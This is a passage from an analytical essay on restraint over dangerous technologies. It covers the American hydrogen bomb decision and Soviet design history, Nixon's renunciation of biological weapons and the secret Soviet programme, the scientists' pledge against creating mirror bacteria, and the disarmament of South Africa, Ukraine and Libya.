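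In June a specialist on the Soviet Union also told the panel that he saw no reason to postpone larger weapons, because the Soviet Union would clearly develop them in any case. He thought that statements of policy could never persuade its leaders of American good intentions. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed the minutes, which also mention a different view expressed elsewhere in the discussions. Officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test to produce usable weapons, so delaying the test would probably have delayed the weapons too, a clear disadvantage if the specialist was right.

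The test took place on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Testifying in 1954 at hearings on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Bush called the test a grave error and a turning point. The charges against Oppenheimer included his support for postponing it.

Nobody put the offer to the Soviet government, so we can't know how it would have answered. A refusal would have delayed the United States by a few months. Acceptance would have been riskier, because the Soviet Union could have used the time to catch up and then tested without warning. The American lead would have shrunk, though the stock of atomic bombs would have kept growing.

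### The tests of 1952 to 1955

The American device exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons. It weighed about 80 tons and was an experiment rather than a usable weapon. Later that month the United States tested a fission bomb of half a megaton, which Bethe had first proposed as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that an aircraft could carry. About 20 per cent of its energy came from fusion. The Soviet government called it a hydrogen bomb, but its designers could not increase its power indefinitely, and Bethe described it as "a glorified booster". On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb that it could easily adapt for aircraft. On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a new type of bomb at 1.6 megatons, deliberately half its full predicted power.

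The advisers of 1949 were right that American work would not deter the Soviet Union and that the United States would detect Soviet tests. They gave the American project a better-than-even chance, which now looks cautious, since it took three years. But they underestimated Soviet progress. They thought the Soviet Union might need more than ten years to build a bomb of the most powerful type, and it took six. No war has tested their claim that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. In 1952 one of the panel's visitors said that a single improved fission bomb could already destroy any American city except a few of the largest, which supports the claim.

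The Soviet bomb of 1953 shows how a promise could have led to a dispute over definitions. The advisers wanted to ban the hydrogen bomb and keep boosters, although both use fusion. Under the agreement Bush proposed, the Soviet Union could have tested its 400-kiloton bomb and called it a booster. American scientists would have struggled to object, since Bethe described the bomb in much the same way. An agreement that limited the size of explosions would have avoided most of this dispute.

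### York's two alternative worlds

York asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and boosters, and started a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb as soon as it detected the Soviet test of August 1953. He then considered two possible dates for the first Soviet superbomb, the most powerful type of hydrogen bomb.

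| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | By November 1952 | By November 1952 |
| Soviet 400-kiloton bomb | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

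York thought the Soviet Union would probably have needed until 1957 or 1958 because its scientists would not have had the American test of 1952 to learn from or spur them on. The United States would then have been first despite its promise. In the worse case, the Soviet Union might have been first by about five months. York did not think this would have mattered much, because a country usually needs years after a successful test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories.

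He expected a delayed American programme to move at least as fast as the real one. Theoretical work would have continued in the meantime, the booster tests would have produced useful data, and computers had improved greatly between 1950 and 1953. Public support would also have been stronger after a Soviet test.

York concluded that American security would have survived in both worlds. This seems right if security means that the Soviet Union could not have attacked without suffering terrible retaliation, since in 1955 the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. He does less to answer Dean's worry about allies. A Soviet superbomb with no American equivalent could have alarmed Western Europe for those five months even if it changed little militarily.

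York may also have underestimated what the Soviet Union could have done without the American example. Wellerstein and Geist, who used sources that became available much later, report that Soviet scientists had enlarged their 1953 design to a predicted 1.8 megatons and had it ready to test by August 1955. They dropped it because the new type was better. Without the new type, the Soviet Union might still have had a megaton bomb in 1955. But the design used a great deal of scarce material, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of bombs from it. By the two-thirds rule, each 1.8-megaton bomb would have destroyed a little over twice the area that the American 500-kiloton bomb would have, so York's conclusion about security still holds.

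In York's best case, neither country would have invented the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might then have agreed to control it. He thought the chance of this was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

### What Soviet scientists learned from the debris

York's most probable world depends partly on how much the 1952 test helped the Soviet programme. The explosion scattered radioactive debris through the atmosphere, where other countries could collect it. Hirsch and Mathews argue that a skilled laboratory could have used the debris to work out the central idea of the American design. If so, the people who insisted on an early test gave away more information than Fuchs had.

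Hirsch and Mathews rely heavily on Bethe, who told them that the debris could "definitely" have helped Soviet scientists. He thought the three years between the American test and the Soviet test of 1955 were about as long as those scientists would have needed. He also said that British scientists had discovered the idea by studying debris from the 1955 test that the United States had given them. Bethe admitted that he could not prove the Soviet Union had learned in the same way, and Hirsch and Mathews claim only that the information was available.

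Soviet scientists probably did not find it, judging by a secret report of February 1955. In *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) described their work on the American tests of 1954 as their first systematic study of this kind. They had collected only traces from the 1952 test, months after it took place. Even in 1954, their aircraft found only about a hundredth of the radioactivity they had expected, after flying 390,000 kilometres, partly over China.

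Kurchatov and his colleagues could tell that the 1954 bombs used fusion, but thought the bombs resembled the Soviet bomb of 1953, which was of a different type. The study also came too late to have given Soviet designers their idea, since the first record of that idea in the Soviet archives dates from January 1954, before the flights began. Another laboratory might have learned more from the traces from 1952, but no document showing this has come to light.

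Soviet scientists did learn that a very large explosion was possible. When they planned their flights, they assumed that the 1952 test had released 17 megatons. That estimate was too high, but it was about 40 times the power of their own 1953 bomb, which gave them good reason to think a better design existed. They could have learned this without analysing any debris. The advisers had warned against this kind of demonstration in 1949, and York's argument for a Soviet delay is stronger when it rests on the demonstration than when it rests on debris.

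### How the Soviet Union found the design

Soviet physicists called the approach they used in 1955 the "Third Idea". Andrei Sakharov, their leading designer, wrote in his memoirs that several people seemed to have thought of it at the same time. He had claimed credit for his earlier ideas much more plainly, which has made historians suspicious.

The historian Gennady Gorelik compares three explanations in *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, published in Scientific American. German Goncharov, who had worked in Sakharov's group, thought that the huge American explosion of March 1954 prompted physicists to return to a report Fuchs had supplied in 1948. Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspected another spy. Gorelik thinks Sakharov found the idea independently, and that his colleague Yakov Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's report, which Sakharov had never seen. That would explain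 why Sakharov thought others had also been close to it.

Participants also disagreed. Yuly Khariton, who headed the Soviet weapons programme, insisted that the hydrogen bomb was a Soviet invention. Lev Feoktistov, who worked with Zeldovich, thought the idea had appeared suspiciously suddenly and wondered whether a few words from a spy had been enough to prompt it. He also said that no drawings or accurate data had come from abroad.

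Wellerstein and Geist found no sign in the declassified documents that Soviet designers had seen American plans. The January 1954 memo describes the new approach as a way to improve the 1953 bomb, whose limits the same scientists had been trying to overcome. Even after the scientists had a working design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Soviet security services would have had good reason to claim the credit when Sakharov later became a critic of the government, but they never did.

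Some records remain secret, so a spy may have given the Soviet Union a hint, but independent invention explains the known documents better. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the American design came from a series of accidents and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet Union took a similar course. Soviet scientists reached much the same result about three years after the Americans, apparently by a different route. A holder of a dangerous technology should therefore be careful about assuming that nobody else will have the same lucky idea.

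### What Fuchs's information was worth

Fuchs had left the American weapons laboratory in 1946, so he could pass on only the work its scientists had done on the hydrogen bomb by then. Bethe argued in 1952 that every important part of that work had turned out to be wrong, and that a Soviet programme based on it must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that the new design was closer to the ideas of 1946 than Bethe had suggested. He pointed out that Fuchs had worked on something that later proved important.

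Soviet records partly support both Bethe and Teller. One Soviet team worked on a version of the failed American design until it reached a dead end around January 1954, as Bethe would have expected. But Fuchs's 1948 report also contained an early form of the idea that eventually worked, as Teller had feared. Zeldovich read it that spring and apparently missed its importance. The report seems to have been of little use as a source of designs, and may even have delayed the Soviet Union somewhat.

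The hydrogen bomb information that Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union in 1948 mattered more for what it suggested about American work than for its technical content. According to Gorelik, Soviet leaders took its detail as proof of an intensive American programme, although no such programme existed in 1948. In response, they set up a second team that included Sakharov, who invented the basis of the 1953 Soviet bomb within months. Two years later, Fuchs's confession made American officials fear that the Soviet Union was ahead, and helped persuade Truman to order an all-out effort.

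In 1949, therefore, the Soviet government already believed that the United States was working hard on the bomb, and a public American promise alone would probably not have changed its mind. An agreement not to test might have had a better chance, because Soviet leaders could have checked for themselves whether the Americans were keeping it.

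## Biology: the 1969 renunciation and the pledge not to make mirror bacteria

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons that the United States had already built, tested and stockpiled. In December 2024 a group of scientists asked the world never to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes that some of them had once hoped to make. The Soviet Union probably had biological weapons too when Nixon gave them up, whereas nobody had yet made mirror bacteria when the scientists made their request.

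### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had stockpiled two lethal microbes, three others meant to make people too ill to fight, and two toxins (poisons made by living things). Jonathan Tucker, a historian of the decision, points out in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had produced usable weapons.

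The National Security Council spent six months in 1969 reviewing American policy on chemical and biological weapons, and found no compelling military advantage in the biological ones. They take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled asking him whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon said the United States would never use them, and added, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

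In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist advising the government, visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, where an officer told him that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson came to see this as the best reason not to develop germ weapons. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons. If American scientists pioneered a cheap way to kill on a similar scale, they would be doing the difficult research for weaker states, and the United States would end up with more enemies able to destroy its cities.

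Meselson was well placed to make this case. He knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and had persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the two men ran into each other at an airport when Kissinger was looking into the subject.

His argument resembles Lord St Vincent's objection to Fulton's mines, except that in 1969 the strong country's main rival, the Soviet Union, could already make the weapon. American restraint could not change that, so the argument applied only to weaker states. Nixon relied on nuclear deterrence against the Soviet Union, and in that case the decision model above can favour restraint even if restraint does not slow the rival.

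In the same announcement, Nixon promised only not to use chemical weapons first, and kept the American stockpile to deter a chemical attack. Chemical weapons act quickly enough to affect a battle, and officials thought an enemy might not believe a threat to answer nerve gas with nuclear weapons. They could have raised the same doubt about a small biological attack, but they had much less use for biological weapons.

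The decision was easier politically because critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon could show restraint by giving up weapons that few commanders wanted, and still use the gas and herbicides.

### What the promise allowed

The United States promised to destroy its stocks of biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence. The army went on studying vaccines, treatments and ways to detect an attack, although the Nixon Foundation writes that the country would stop all research. Nixon's written order also permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where needed to work out a defence.

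The November announcement did not settle whether the promise covered toxins. Toxins come from living things but do not multiply or spread from person to person, and chemists can make some of them without any organism. Parts of the government wanted to treat them as chemical weapons and keep them. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to all toxins, however they were made. If he had exempted toxins made by chemists, a rival would have had to find out how the United States made a poison to know whether it had broken the promise.

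The army destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s, and Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research centre. But in 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA still had a small quantity of shellfish toxin, which an official had kept despite the president's order. The amount was far too small to be a military threat, but the episode shows that a government can break a promise without its leaders knowing, and that foreign governments had some reason to doubt what American officials told them.

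### A treaty without inspectors

In his announcement, Nixon supported a British draft treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union had wanted a treaty that covered chemical weapons too, but in 1971 it accepted one on biological weapons alone. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and nearly every country has now joined.

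Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Whether the treaty allows an activity therefore depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb, even though the microbe and much of the equipment would be the same.

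The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. American officials could accept this because they had already decided to do without the weapons. They gave up nothing more in return for the Soviet signature, so a Soviet violation would not leave the United States with a weaker arsenal than it had already chosen.

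Governments later spent several years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of American companies and defensive laboratories. Coe and Vaynman found much the same conflict in other arms control talks.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but did much of its work for the military. Former officials have said the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

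In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first thought this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site, which showed that the anthrax had come through the air.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and later Russian officials again denied that an offensive programme had existed. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their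 Future* describes Yeltsin's statement as an admission of what Americans had long known. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but they learned the scale of the programme only from defectors.

### Why the Soviet Union carried on

Some Soviet officials did not believe Nixon's renunciation. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had just hidden their programme better. He joined the Soviet programme only in 1975, so he can report what its staff believed but not why the leadership had expanded it.

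The United States may have encouraged this disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to persuade Soviet intelligence that secret American work on biological weapons was continuing. If he was right, the FBI was undermining a promise that another part of the government was keeping. Historians do not know how Soviet leaders interpreted the false reports, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

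The programme also had supporters who stood to gain from it whatever the Americans did. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so it had officers and laboratory staff with an interest in continuing. Soviet genetics had suffered badly under Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin who rejected the subject, and ambitious biologists wanted to catch up with the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading member of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses, and the weapons budget funded research that civilian budgets might not have covered.

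Alibek's later experience suggests that these interests were strong. In December 1991 he visited several American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the American offensive programme had ended. By his account, his superiors then wanted a report claiming the opposite. Disbelief that the Americans had stopped probably made the expansion easier to defend in the 1970s, but if it had been the main reason for the programme, officials would probably have welcomed what the delegation found.

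A promise that outsiders could verify might still have given Soviet officials who wanted to spend the money on something else evidence to use within their own government. Nobody can say whether there were enough of these officials to make a difference, because most of the military records are still closed.

### Whether the renunciation failed

Nixon's decision did not stop Soviet work, and may have made it more attractive by giving Soviet scientists a chance to get ahead. But the decision did not depend on Soviet restraint, because his officials had concluded that the United States did not need the weapons. The Soviet programme did not prove them wrong. No state attacked the United States with germs in the following decades, though this is only weak evidence for the policy, because nuclear weapons and the practical drawbacks of germs might have prevented an attack even if the American programme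 had continued.

The clearest drawback was in defence. The United States did not know what Soviet laboratories were making, so its doctors could not prepare for it. An American arsenal would have helped only a little. American scientists would have learned more about their own weapons, but a vaccine against those would not necessarily have worked against a different Soviet strain.

The defensive research that Nixon kept also carried a risk. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before he could be tried. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later said the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, someone in the United States'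 own defensive programme carried out the deadliest biological attack on the country in that period.

Meselson mainly hoped that weaker states would stay out, and most did. Iraq and South Africa ran programmes in the 1980s, and American officials now accuse Russia and North Korea of having them, though both deny it. Even so, far fewer countries have tried to make biological weapons than could have. This is partly because the work is difficult and depends on practical skill that few teams acquire. The treaty probably helped too, since a government that wants such a weapon has to hide it from its own people as well as from foreigners. Nixon's decision made the treaty much easier to agree, which seems a better reason to call the decision a success than any effect it had on Soviet behaviour.

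### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with "left-handed" building blocks in its proteins and "right-handed" ones in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once. If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, they will almost certainly never exist on Earth. A promise not to make them could therefore achieve more than a similar promise about natural germs, which anyone can collect.

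Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, as a glove fits only one hand. In experiments, the body's enzymes had trouble cutting mirror proteins into the pieces that alert the immune system, and the proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin or the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it did not recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host.

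The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. They would have more trouble finding food because many nutrients also have a handedness, but they could still use the nutrients that don't. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread across many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

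They did not think safeguards would solve this. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depended on a substance found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that protection. Once somebody had made a safe version, others could repeat the work without the safeguard. Antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

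### From a goal to a warning

In 2018 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop to find ambitious new projects for synthetic biology, the field that designs and builds living systems. Somebody suggested mirror cells. DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who recalled that none of the 80 or 90 specialists in the room thought it was a bad idea. They expected mirror cells to advance the field and help produce drugs that the body would break down more slowly.

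The foundation awarded two grants the following year, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Their stated aim was to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of one of the grants signed the 2024 warning. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* describes how the biochemist Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, had worked towards mirror cells and now fears irreversible harm.

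Most of the 38 authors were sceptical of the danger at first, but changed their minds after immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists had examined it together. The 2018 workshop may have missed the danger because most of its participants were experts in building cells, and few knew how the body responds to them. The warning is more persuasive because some of its authors were arguing against their own research plans.

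"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that funders refuse to support such work. In the 1970s scientists paused some genetic engineering, agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference and then went ahead, and in 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. The mirror bacteria proposal, by contrast, has no end date. Scientists could look for reassuring evidence by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, but they could not test a whole bacterium without breaking the promise.

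### Why the authors went public

The warning was a possible information hazard, but its authors judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so a reader could not act on it soon. Scientists had also already discussed the idea openly, and a government agency had paid for work on it.

Silence would also have let that work continue. In 1939 Szilard could ask a few physicists to withhold their papers, but a private request could not have reached every laboratory and funder that might support mirror cells, and the authors would have had to explain the danger to anyone they asked to stop. They also wanted other experts to check their reasoning. Publishing in 2024 let those experts do so before any company or government had spent much money on making mirror cells or had a product to defend.

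They proposed that any research on defences be done openly, with international partners, and without making mirror bacteria or their most important components. The American programme after 1969 could not reassure other countries in this way, because it studied real pathogens and kept some of its work secret.

### How strong the case is

Nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium, so the warning rests on experiments with single molecules and on general biology. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers question raising alarms and calling for a halt so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it less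 able to infect ordinary cells.

Many familiar germs need to attach to particular molecules in their host, and a mirror version might be unable to. Adamala and colleagues reply that a bacterium facing almost no immune response might not need to, because it would only have to get into the body and grow. This is one of the main uncertainties about the size of the danger, and experiments could narrow it, for example by measuring how much of an immune response mirror molecules provoke.

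The critics' objection about timing is weaker. A halt now does little harm, since nobody can make mirror bacteria yet and its proponents think other methods can produce most of the useful mirror molecules. It would do more harm if it discouraged research on those molecules, which depends on how carefully the rules are written.

Countries also have little reason to race to make mirror bacteria. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, which a government could keep away from its own people while threatening its enemies, the bacteria would infect its own population and crops if they spread as feared. Having them would not protect it from somebody else's either. Most governments can therefore promise not to make them without worrying much about what they give up.

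The harder problem is that a single exception could undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups eventually become able to make mirror bacteria, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within twenty years is about 98 per cent. A promise by one of the ten not to make them would barely change that figure. If rules and professional disapproval left only two groups, each with a 0.2 per cent chance per year, it would fall to about 8 per cent. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* argues for this reason that self-restraint by scientists is not enough, and that it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology was within reach.

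### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules are useful, so nearly everyone in the debate wants some of the research to continue. Adamala and colleagues proposed that no one produce a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on making smaller mirror molecules for drugs and research, or on most work with ordinary synthetic cells.

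The mirror ribosome falls between these. A ribosome makes a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine much more easily than chemists can now, but a mirror cell would also need one. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the development of mirror ribosomes as a direct step towards mirror life and suggests that the United States and China agree to limit it.

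Where the line is drawn determines how much work would remain for someone who decided to break the rules, much as a country's breakout time depends on what it keeps. If the rule banned only the final steps and laboratories around the world had working mirror ribosomes, fewer difficult steps would remain before a living mirror cell. If laboratories stopped before the ribosome, patients might wait longer for some drugs or never get them. Accepting the ribosome is reasonable for people who expect the other barriers to remain high, but the case for stopping earlier is stronger for those who expect them to fall quickly, perhaps with help from AI.

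Estimates of those barriers vary. DeMarco reports that researchers expect creating mirror microbes to take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. The Congressional Research Service compares the effort needed to make one within a decade to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Large governments and some companies could afford either.

### Meetings and rules in 2025 and 2026

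The group that issued the warning had planned discussions for 2025, and scientists met that year in Paris and Manchester. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a joint statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and on 28 September specialists met at the National University of Singapore. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

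On 20 July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous biological research, including the creation of mirror organisms. Seven years earlier, the government had been funding work towards mirror cells. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose existing grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

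The policy does not outlaw making mirror bacteria, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would take new legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but the policy only encourages private laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures. Designing an organism on a computer is generally still allowed. Research that might lead to a forbidden result can still get funding if an independent board decides that it would not lead to one, so the board may have to decide whether a mirror ribosome is acceptable. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

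Some scientists dislike the policy as a whole, for reasons that have little to do with mirror bacteria. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight but thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to the report, no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now.

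## Countries that gave up weapons programmes

When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it kept nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Other governments have given up the most powerful weapons they had or hoped to make, and several later came under attack. People often conclude that no government should disarm.

The five best-known cases are South Africa, Ukraine, Libya, Iraq and Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, helped check all of them.

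| | What it held | What it promised | What it destroyed or sent away | Who checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six atomic bombs | To join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1991) | The bombs and design papers, but not the uranium | IAEA, with wide access | Majority rule in 1994, no attack |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads and a few thousand smaller ones | To join the treaty (1994) | All the warheads, plus missiles and silos | American inspectors and the IAEA | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 |
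| Libya | Centrifuge parts, bomb drawings and mustard gas | To end its nuclear and chemical programmes (2003) | The nuclear equipment and some of the gas | American and British teams, IAEA, chemical weapons inspectors | Uprising and NATO air campaign in 2011 |
| Iraq | Chemical and biological weapons and an unfinished nuclear programme | To disarm on United Nations terms (1991) | Nearly everything, much of it in secret | United Nations inspectors and the IAEA, with a gap from 1998 to 2002 | American-led invasion in 2003 |
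| Iran | No known bomb, but 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium | Not to procure or develop nuclear weapons (2026) | Nothing under the agreement | Nobody at the bombed sites | Renewed fighting within weeks |

### South Africa

South Africa built six atomic bombs and had begun a seventh. In the 1980s it was fighting in Angola against forces backed by Soviet weapons and tens of thousands of Cuban troops, and because of apartheid, few countries would have come to its aid. Its officials planned to reveal the bombs if the country faced defeat, hoping the United States would step in to prevent their use.

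By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, Cuba had agreed to leave Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. In February 1990 he closed the plant that enriched uranium for South Africa's nuclear bombs and ordered officials to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons, without disclosing that it had ever had any. De Klerk did not tell parliament about them until 24 March 1993. Critics suspected that he had also wanted to keep the bombs from the African National Congress, which was likely to win the country's first free elections.

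Before the announcement, officials destroyed the technical documents, reportedly about 12,000 of them. This made it harder for a later government to rebuild the bombs, but it also left the inspectors with less evidence. They relied mainly on records that the officials had kept. Adolf von Baeckmann and two colleagues at the IAEA later described how inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. At first the figures did not seem to match South Africa's declaration, but after more work the inspectors concluded that they were consistent.

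South Africa let inspectors go where they liked and interview people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors also watched workers fill in two shafts in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests.

South Africa kept its enriched uranium after giving up its weapons programme. Outside estimates put the stock at about 220 kilograms, enough for several bombs. South Africa used some of it to make medical isotopes and refused American requests to give it up. In 2007, armed men broke into the site where the uranium was stored, which made the risk of theft obvious. The stock would also let a future government build a bomb much faster than if it had to enrich uranium first, though it would have to remove the material while IAEA inspectors were monitoring it.

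De Klerk gave up a deterrent whose main purpose had disappeared, so his decision is only weak evidence of what would happen to a country that disarmed while enemies were still at its border.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with more nuclear warheads than Britain, France and China together. Soviet and then Russian officers moved the smaller ones to Russia by May 1992, but about 1,900 long-range warheads remained.

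Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, American money and promises about its security. On 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to act if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, although Russia had a veto there. They did not promise to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left in June 1996, and Ukraine spent several more years destroying silos, missiles and bombers with American help.

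Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked the signatories to meet, as the memorandum allowed, but the Russian foreign minister did not attend. President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia owed nothing. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

People still disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Officers in Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have ordered a launch, though it could probably have stopped one from its territory. Warheads also need regular maintenance, and Ukraine had no factories for making or servicing them. Its long-range missiles could reach the United States, which made them poorly suited to targets just across the Russian border.

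Ukraine had Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory and employed some of the Soviet Union's best missile engineers. Some analysts in the 1990s thought it could take control of at least part of the arsenal within a year or two. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it could not otherwise defend itself against Russia. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), takes Ukraine's technical abilities seriously but stresses the harm that keeping the weapons would have done to a new and nearly bankrupt country that needed Western recognition and aid.

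Ukraine therefore gave up only the chance to build a deterrent, since it did not have a working one. That chance may still have been valuable, because a Ukraine that survived the isolation and finished the work might have deterred the 2022 invasion. But Russia would have had strong reason to act before the work was finished, and in 1993 the United States would hardly have tried to stop Russia.

### Libya

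On 19 December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced nuclear and chemical weapons after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Two months earlier, Western governments had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so he knew how much they had found out.

Gaddafi gave up little that he could have used soon, since much of his nuclear equipment was still in its crates. American aircraft flew the bomb drawings and the most sensitive parts to Tennessee in January 2004, and a ship took most of the rest in March. Bulldozers crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs that Libya had built for chemical weapons. Destroying the mustard gas took much longer, and about half of the declared stock was still in storage when an uprising began in February 2011. After Gaddafi's fall, the new government found some mustard gas and shells that he had never declared and that inspectors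 had missed for seven years.

In return for Libya's 2003 agreement to give up its weapons programmes, the United States lifted sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces until rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, a North Korean official said the 2003 agreement had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it.

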